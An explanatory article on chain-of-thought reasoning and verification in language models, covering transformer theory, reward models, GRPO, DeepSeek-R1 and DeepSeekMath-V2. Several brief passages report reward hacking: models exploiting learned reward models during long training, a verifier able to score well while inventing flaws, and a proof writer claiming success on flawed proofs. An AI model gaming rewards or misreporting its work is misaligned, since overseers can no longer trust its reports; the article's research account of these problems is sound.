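# Chain-of-thought reasoning and ground-truth checking in foundation models

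## What chain-of-thought reasoning and ground-truth checking are

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which take in and produce text. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Ground-truth checking means comparing a step or an answer with something accepted as correct, such as a known answer, a test result, a proof checker's output or a source document. Writing out steps lets a model do more computation before it answers, but the steps alone are not a reason to believe the result. Researchers disagree about how closely checking can be integrated with the reasoning and how much of the checking the model itself can do.

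### How a transformer produces text

Essentially all large language models are transformers, a type of network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes from the ground up. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part computes how relevant the earlier positions are to each position and adds in a weighted sum of their information. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks a token from that distribution. Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields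 one token.

To write more than one token, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again. If *f* is the function that maps a text to its next token, and the dot stands for joining two strings, then the text after *k* further tokens is

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

A language model produces all its text, including its reasoning, through this loop. Later passes can use the internal results of earlier positions, but a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token.

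The function *f* takes text as input and outputs one more token of text, so nothing in the loop refers to the world. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not change this. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as learning to predict the next token of a large unlabelled body of text. A prediction scores well if it matches the next token in the document, so a false sentence that many documents repeat is as good as a true one. Models trained this way do tend to produce true statements on subjects where the documents are mostly right, but that accuracy comes from the people who wrote the documents. A reasoning step is produced by the same procedure, so it is a likely continuation of the text before it and may or may not be a correct inference.

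### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

The practice of writing out steps has two main origins. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that language models could write simple programs but failed to add long numbers or predict a program's output. They attributed this to the single forward pass, which gives a hard problem no more computation than an easy one, so they trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Trained on sums of up to eight digits, models above a certain size learned to add this way, while models without the scratchpad failed even at the largest size tested. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size.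 The scratchpad helped only when there was enough training data. With only 374 human-written Python tasks for training, a model that wrote out each program's execution line by line got 5% of the outputs right, and one that answered directly got 10%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used prompting instead of training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer, and the model then reasoned the same way about a new question. GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, according to figures reproduced by Plaat and colleagues. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Accuracy rose little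 or not at all on problems that needed a single step. Today's reasoning models need no worked examples because their developers train them, usually by reward, to write long chains unprompted.

### Why written steps help

The main theoretical explanation concerns serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A forward pass does many operations in parallel, but it can perform only as many in sequence as the network has layers, a number fixed when the network is built. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing *T* steps raises the number of possible serial operations from the depth of the network to *T*.

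Suppose someone repeatedly swaps five cups on a table, and a model must say where each cup ends up. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap needs to work out only one swap per token. A model that must answer at once has to combine all the swaps within its fixed stack of layers, which complexity theorists widely conjecture is impossible for long sequences. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a task of this kind and on two others that theorists believe are inherently serial. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they needed many layers or failed. For comparison, the researchers also tested modular addition, which parallel circuits can do. Its simplest case, deciding whether a count is odd or even, needed only one layer and no written steps.

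Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made the relation between steps and power exact. They asked which problems some transformer can solve if it may write t(n) tokens, each counted as a step, before answering an input of length *n*. Earlier work had shown that transformers that write no tokens before answering can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose gates may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The paper considers step counts that grow logarithmically, linearly or polynomially with *n*. For an input of a thousand tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about ten, a linear number is about a thousand, and a polynomial number may be a million or more.

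- A logarithmic number of steps adds little. The solvable problems stay within L, the class that a machine can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input. Deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links remains out of reach, unless L is larger than theorists believe.
- A linear number of steps lets a transformer simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are an example. The solvable problems still fall within the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class.
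- A polynomial number of steps yields exactly P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof for automata, the model reads the input and then writes the automaton's current state as a token. On the following pass, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part uses that symbol and the state in the newest token to look up the state that follows. A full computer, modeled as a Turing machine, also needs a memory tape, which no fixed-size vector can hold. Each token in the construction therefore records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read a cell, the model finds the last token for which the machine was at that cell.

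These results assume an idealised transformer whose numbers gain a few bits as the text grows (logarithmic precision). Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, which show what steps make possible, also assume that each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the best-matching positions, and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The Turing machine construction further requires that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions. Li and colleagues have since tightened the limit for a logarithmic number of steps, showing that with logarithmic precision, those steps do not take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

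The claim that a polynomial number of steps lets a model solve problems outside TC⁰ also depends on the conjecture that P is larger than TC⁰. Few theorists doubt this conjecture, but nobody has proved it, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a result that does not depend on it. For any reasonable step budget r(n) that is at least linear, and any ε > 0, a model can solve strictly more problems with a budget of r(n)¹⁺ᵋ than with r(n), so there is no length past which further steps stop adding power. The theorem only compares longer chains with shorter ones, and its method does not work below a linear number of steps.

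A theorem about what some transformer can express doesn't establish what a trained one will learn, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge about their constructions. The practical evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't quite test it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a list of words, and asked for the sum. When asked to answer directly, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not chain more than about six additions at 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes out its reasoning, managed over 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues concede that a sum can in principle be computed in parallel, so the limit on serial computation cannot fully explain why the models failed without written steps.

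The number of tokens alone does not explain the benefit either. In one control, Wei and colleagues prompted the model to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed, and accuracy was about the same as when the model answered directly. This is roughly what one would expect from the constructions, where each token carries a state forward, because a dot carries no state.

### What can serve as ground truth

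According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a scratchpad keeps intermediate results available for later steps but does not check whether each step follows from the last. That check requires a verifier, which may be a program, a person or another model, and a standard to judge the steps against.

The simplest ground truth is a known answer. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the recorded answer is 72. A program can compare a model's answer with the recorded one, but this checks only the last line of the reasoning. Code can be checked by running tests. The problems that Nye and colleagues took from a standard programming set each come with three pairs of inputs and outputs, so passing shows only that a program is right on those three inputs. A formal proof allows a more thorough check, because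 a proof checker examines every inference, but it works only for statements in a formal language. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such reasoning, used in theorem proving and the verification of software and hardware, from reasoning in natural language. If someone translates the question into the formal language wrongly, the checker will certify a proof of the wrong statement, so the definition of a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong result, includes the condition that the problem statement is correct. The last kind of ground truth, a source document, can show that a statement has support, though the document may itself be mistaken.

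The kinds differ in how much of the reasoning they cover, which matters because a chain of thought can be right in three senses that are easily confused. Its answer can be correct. Its steps can be valid, meaning that each follows from the ones before it. Its steps can also be faithful, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced the answer. If a model writes that Natalia sold 36 clips in each month, it reaches the correct answer, 72, through invalid steps. If it has memorised the answer 72 from its training data and then writes a flawless derivation, the answer is correct and the steps are valid, but they are not faithful. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and carries it through to a wrong answer, the steps are faithful but invalid.

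Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which a model called LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found that two of them used faulty reasoning. That rate is low, but the problems were easy and their numerical answers are hard to guess, so there is no reason to expect the same rate on yes-or-no questions. They could not measure faithfulness by reading the chains. They wrote that a chain suggests how the model "might have" reached an answer, and left the computation behind it as an open question.

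### Where a check can sit

A check can be part of training, part of the network, or part of a program around the model. During training, the model attempts problems, a program compares the results with the ground truth, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model keeps what it learned, but the check no longer runs once training ends. Within the network, components such as layers or an additional output can judge a step as part of the forward pass. A program around the model, called a harness, can run the code, call the proof checker or look up the document, and then accept the model's output or send it back. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a harness as the software that turns a single-pass model into a system able to take many actions, and counts tools, memory and retry logic among its parts.

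Strictly, only the second of these three builds verification "into the architecture", which means the network's components and how they connect, though people often use the phrase for all three. Training by reward changes the weights but not the architecture, and a harness changes neither. A model that rereads and corrects its own chain is harder to classify, because the checking happens inside the network but no component is dedicated to it. The same weights are used to write each step and to check it.

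### A worked example

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step independently has a 0.98 probability of being right, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The whole chain is then right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

If a checker catches 80% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, the model can redraw each rejected step until the checker accepts it. On each draw, the model produces a right step, which passes, with probability 0.98, and a wrong step that passes with probability 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004. An accepted step is therefore right with probability 0.98 / 0.984, or about 0.996, and all 20 steps in a chain are right about 92% of the time. Redrawing adds only about one extra draw in every three chains. Training that raised the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.6% would have the same effect without a checker. A sound verifier would raise the 92% to 100%, provided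 that the model eventually produced a right version of every step.

The calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, that each redraw is a fresh attempt with the same 98% chance of being correct, and that the checker is equally likely to catch any wrong step. The second assumption fails badly when the model cannot do a step. Every draw is then wrong, and because the checker lets one in five through, the loop accepts a wrong step after five draws on average. Redrawing therefore helps when the model has made a slip, but not when it has misunderstood the step.

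The first assumption is also doubtful, at least for some models. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. For models like these, 67% is too optimistic, and a checker helps more than the calculation suggests, because removing an error also keeps it from causing errors in later steps. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer maintained their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

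## The view that training on checkable answers is enough

Much of the work on reasoning models is based on the hope that training can make each step as reliable as a checker would, so the finished model may not need one. Developers give a model problems whose results a program can confirm and reward the attempts that pass. They expect the model to learn both to reason and to check its own work, because attempts in which it catches its mistakes pass more often.

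Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *DeepSeek-R1*, based on a model they built. They think a pretrained model already has great potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources for reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning means training by reward.

The usual alternative is to have people write out solutions for the model to imitate. Guo and colleagues object that such solutions are costly, that they often leave out the reflection and verification a solver needs, and that imitation limits the model to the level of its examples. They instead reward only results and let the model find its own method, writing that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". They expect machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate well, however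 hard people find it. They make no such claim for tasks such as writing, where a dependable verifier is difficult to build.

### Verifiers that rank finished solutions

The methods behind this view began with a check that ran after training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of using GPT-3 models on GSM8K. In the baseline, they fine-tuned a model on worked solutions and had it write one solution per problem. In the alternative, the model wrote many varied solutions, a second model (the verifier) scored each one, and a program selected the highest-scoring one.

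Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier on examples of right and wrong solutions, which they obtained without human graders. They had the solver write several solutions to each training problem and labeled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier learned to predict this label from the problem and the solution. It also learned to predict the text of the solution, according to *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training verifiers. Researchers now call such a verifier an outcome reward model and the selection procedure best-of-k, where k is the number of solutions.

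Because the marks depend only on the final answer, the verifier also learns to approve of solutions whose errors cancel out.

### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

An outcome reward is a training signal for the final answer alone, and a process reward is a signal for each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two by counting wrong answers and, separately, faults in the written steps. Outcome feedback was enough to make wrong answers rare and needed far fewer labels. Process feedback, or a learned approximation of it, helped make faulty steps rare as well. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, such as a program that can quickly confirm the answer, and process feedback elsewhere. They note that in education, the steps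 themselves may be what the user wants.

Process feedback requires somebody to judge the steps of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one verifier on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. The verifier trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

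In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues replaced human labellers with sampling. To label a step, a program cuts the solution off at that point, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of these rollouts reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step gets a label of 0.75. A cruder variant counts the step as good if any rollout succeeds. All the labels therefore come from checking final answers. However, a label measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is valid. A wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it later, and a valid step gets a low one if the model cannot finish the rest.

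All these verifiers output a number. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had the verifier write out its reasoning about a solution and then answer yes or no. The solution's score is the probability of "yes", averaged over several critiques if there is time. Writing out the steps therefore helps with checking, as it does with solving. Such a verifier is also an ordinary language model, so the same network can in principle learn both to solve and to check. Researchers now train these verifiers by reinforcement learning as well. *LeanPRM* (2026) does so for proofs in ordinary language, and uses Lean, a formal proof checker, to ground its supervision of the steps.

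### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the learned verifier, and the reward is used to train the solver itself. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero this way from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it any worked solutions. They prompted the model only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward weighted correct formatting and correct answers equally. A program checked mathematical answers against recorded ones and checked code by running tests. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models because they had found that models learn to exploit them during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

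At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, scores every attempt against the others at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns reward rᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the attempt's "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

If 2 of 8 attempts in a group are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep training stable, one further term limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's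 probability, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

A correct attempt counts for more when fewer attempts in its group are correct. If only 1 of 8 attempts is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If 7 of 8 are right, each of those 7 gets +0.38. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

The formula does not include the steps. If one of the two right attempts reached its answer by bad reasoning, it gets the same +1.73, and training reinforces its faulty lines along with the rest. A wrong attempt whose only error is in its last line gets −0.58 on every valid line before it. The method relies on valid steps leading to right answers more often than invalid ones over many problems, so that valid steps gain on balance. This works best where answers are hard to guess. The training data that Guo and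 colleagues describe also include 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a blind guess gets the full reward at least one time in eight. They excluded mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines how training on checkable answers affects the chain of thought. One measure cuts the chain short at successive points to see how much the model's answer depends on it. The other tests whether a second model can tell from the chain which answer it leads to. The paper concludes that outcome rewards alone do not guarantee either property, and it tries adding both measures to the reward.

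An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can give different parts of an attempt different credit. It uses a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict from each partial attempt how much reward will follow. Guo and colleagues point out that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. When they compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

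### What R1-Zero's training produced

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

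Guo and colleagues attach as much importance to how the responses changed. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation. No worked example had taught it to do this. To measure how common such behaviour was, three experts listed words that suggest rechecking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

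The word counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. Longer responses contain more of every word, so the model may not have been rechecking a larger share of its steps. Guo and colleagues also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" became common, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped at that step. The model can also write these words without checking anything.

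Guo and colleagues report that the base model's pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data very probably included examples of people and other models rechecking their work. On this reading, the reward made an existing behaviour more frequent.

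R1, the model that followed R1-Zero, is weaker evidence on this point because its developers taught it to recheck its work. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on several thousand rewritten chains, preferring reasoning that included reflection and verification. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 selected examples, and applied reinforcement learning again. They used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%, which suggests that the checkable rewards had already produced most of the gain in mathematics. The longer process helped more in competitive programming, where it raised the model's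 rating from 1444 to 2029.

### One model that proves and grades

A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so R1's training left proofs out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often judge a proof valid when it has obvious flaws. The paper describes the clearest attempt so far to train one model to do both the reasoning and the checking.

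They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 proof problems from a public archive of contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to write a critique listing any problems with the proof and then give a score. If the critique followed the required format, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is the mathematician's.

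Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if it invents every flaw it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques too, and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. This increase shows that the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly, but it is only indirect evidence that mathematicians would rate them highly too.

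The proof writer came next, with the verifier's score as its reward. Shao and colleagues found that it could repair a proof when given outside criticism, but when it graded its own work in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the task so that every response had to contain a proof and a critique of that proof, written to the verifier's rules. The reward for a correctly formatted response became

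R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique).

The verifier gives the proof score. The accuracy term is again one minus the distance between the two scores, and the quality term is based on the meta-verifier's standard. If the self-critique gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
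|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the model gets the most reward by scoring it accurately. It gets much more by fixing the proof before submitting it, so training encourages it to look for flaws while it can still repair them. But a self-score counts as accurate if it agrees with the verifier, so when the verifier misses a flaw, the model gets the full reward for missing it too.

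As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for mathematicians to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. The verifier wrote many independent critiques of each new proof, and a vote across repeated runs of meta-verification decided whether the reported flaws were real. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no critique found a real flaw, the proof got a 1. The remaining unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that in spot checks the automated grades agreed well with expert judgement. Even so, by the end the model was learning from grades produced by another version of itself, and the mathematicians' standard influenced it indirectly, through the earlier rounds.

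The result is one network that both writes and grades proofs. In each round of training, the proof writer started from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills.

Shao and colleagues gave this network a great deal of computation for the hardest contests. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. A program selected the best-scoring proofs, and the network revised each one using some of its critiques. This continued for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proof. The network solved 5 of the 6 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It also reached gold level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The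 2024 problems had been public for about a year, so some may have overlapped with the training data.

These contest results deserve more weight than the paper's comparison on 91 in-house problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's own verifier judged that comparison, and the model had been trained to score well with that kind of judge. The contest results are also direct evidence about self-checking. On the problems the model failed to solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, and its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks.

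Sixty-four checks by one network are not equivalent to a sound verifier. The critiques all come from the same weights, so a flaw that the network systematically misses can survive any number of them. If each critique instead had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases.

### Work that followed in 2026

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to verify their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. The smallest one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did better on every benchmark. The models trained to verify also wrote much shorter chains of thought. The paper attributes this to their improved ability to tell when a solution is likely to be wrong, which reduces pointless rechecking. This is good evidence for the view, because practice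 at checking improved problem solving, which the training had not rewarded.

Work on harder mathematics has relied on both training and the program around the model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, surveys the systems that came after DeepSeekMath-V2. Nemotron-Cascade 2 showed that compact models can approach the best open models at writing proofs. Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, has separate components that generate, verify and revise, and it moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics. The survey also mentions that in 2025 Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level by putting a loop of verification and revision around publicly available models, with no special training in grading proofs. Some of DeepSeekMath-V2's success may therefore be due to its search procedure, which a program runs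 from outside the network.

### Does the training add ability?

Critics of this view accept that accuracy rises but doubt that the model learns to solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A high *k* therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does.

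The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a problem set called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts each. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good chains more frequent but loses some rare ones, and that it does not create new kinds of reasoning.

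The obvious alternative explanation is lucky guessing, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to show much. The same pattern appeared in code, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

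A different method led to a similar conclusion. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model out of its base model. They first used the reasoning model's internal activations to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories. Each category stands for a reasoning operation, such as verifying an intermediate result or backtracking. For each one, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that operation when added to its activations. Then they ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the text, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

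For models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. In the largest pair, the hybrid came closer to the reasoning model on GSM8K (base 69.5%, hybrid 95.5%, reasoning 97.2%) than on the harder MATH500 (61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%). When the researchers replaced the vectors with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. For models trained by distillation, or imitating the written chains of a stronger model, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended what a model could solve.

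Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. But in their hybrid, the reasoning model runs beside the base model throughout and determines when each operation is used. The researchers also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's predictions. They tested only mathematics, and they concede that the low figure for distilled models may partly reflect the limits of their method.

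The GRPO formula gives one reason to expect such a ceiling. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from problems beyond its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this diagnosis of standard training but argues that a curriculum, which controls what the model practises and in what order, can overcome this obstacle. It proposes a fair test, in which the boundary has moved if the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of attempts.

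*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and points to studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues that a model can perfect sub-tasks it already solves some of the time, then combine them into long chains that the base model never produced. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the chain succeeds more than a third of the time, and the model has in practice gained a new solution built from steps the base model could already do.

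The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new and partly about how widely the existing results apply. Yue and colleagues studied open models, mostly between 7 and 32 billion parameters, with training runs far smaller than R1's, and they leave open whether models trained for longer would eventually overtake the base model. Their evidence is strong for models of that kind, but it does not establish a limit for the method, and the 2026 replies give specific reasons to doubt that there is one.

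Even if the critics are right, a gain in pass@1 is valuable because a model that is usually right the first time depends less on a verifier. A base model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who has a verifier to identify the correct attempt.

### What remains in the weights

The systems differ in what they keep once training is over.

| System | Present only in training | In the weights afterwards | Left to a program around the model |
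|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier of Cobbe and colleagues | Recorded answers | A solver and a separate verifier | Sampling and ranking solutions |
| R1-Zero | Recorded answers and code tests | One model that reasons and often rechecks | Nothing |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematicians' grades and the automatic grading that replaced them | One model that writes and grades proofs | Collecting critiques, selecting proofs and sending them back for revision |

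After training, R1-Zero keeps the habits that earned rewards but has no access to the answer key or the test runner. R1 also cannot call a calculator or a search engine, which Guo and colleagues hoped to change in its next version. When such a model rechecks a line of algebra, it generates more text from the same weights and has nothing external to compare that text with.

DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps more, because training also put the verifier's skill into its weights. That skill reflects the standard mathematicians applied when grading contest proofs, which later rounds of automatic grading extended. The model can still apply this standard to an unsolved problem, but it has no mathematician's grade to correct its mistakes.

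## The view that the checker must stand outside the model

Some researchers think a model should never make the final judgment on its own work. They want the model to propose a solution and a separate program to accept or reject it by fixed rules every time the system runs. The program should be a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong solution to the problem as stated. A confident tone or plausible argument may fool a learned verifier but cannot influence this program.

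### Proposing and checking

Kambhampati and colleagues set out the best-known version of this design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They argue that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help by supplying approximate knowledge and proposing candidate plans.

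An LLM-Modulo system runs in a loop in which the model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. Some critics test hard constraints, such as whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, and others test soft ones, such as a user's preferences. If a critic finds a fault, the system describes it in a new prompt and the model tries again.

Suppose the task is to paint a ceiling and a ladder, and the model proposes to paint the ladder first. A hard critic has a formal description of what each action requires and what it changes. The critic applies the first action, which makes the ladder wet, and then checks the second, which requires a dry ladder. It reports that the second action is impossible, and the model can reverse the order.

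Both subgoals are easy alone, but their interaction makes the problem difficult. Kambhampati and colleagues think that many claims about planning by language models rest on confusing general knowledge of how people do something with a plan that would work. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats an argument made for the design, that reported successes come either from cases where the subgoals hardly interact or from cases where a person does the verification by prompting until the plan looks acceptable.

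The claim that language models cannot plan dates from before the current reasoning models, and the olympiad results of DeepSeekMath-V2 make an equally sweeping claim about proofs hard to defend. But the case for a sound verifier does not depend on the model being weak. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed solution is right, and suppose that a checker accepts every right solution and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

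p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If *f* is 5% and the model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted solutions are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about 17% are. An imperfect checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where users need it most. With a sound verifier, *f* is zero and every accepted solution is right. The model's ability then affects only the number of attempts, which averages 100 when *p* is 1%.

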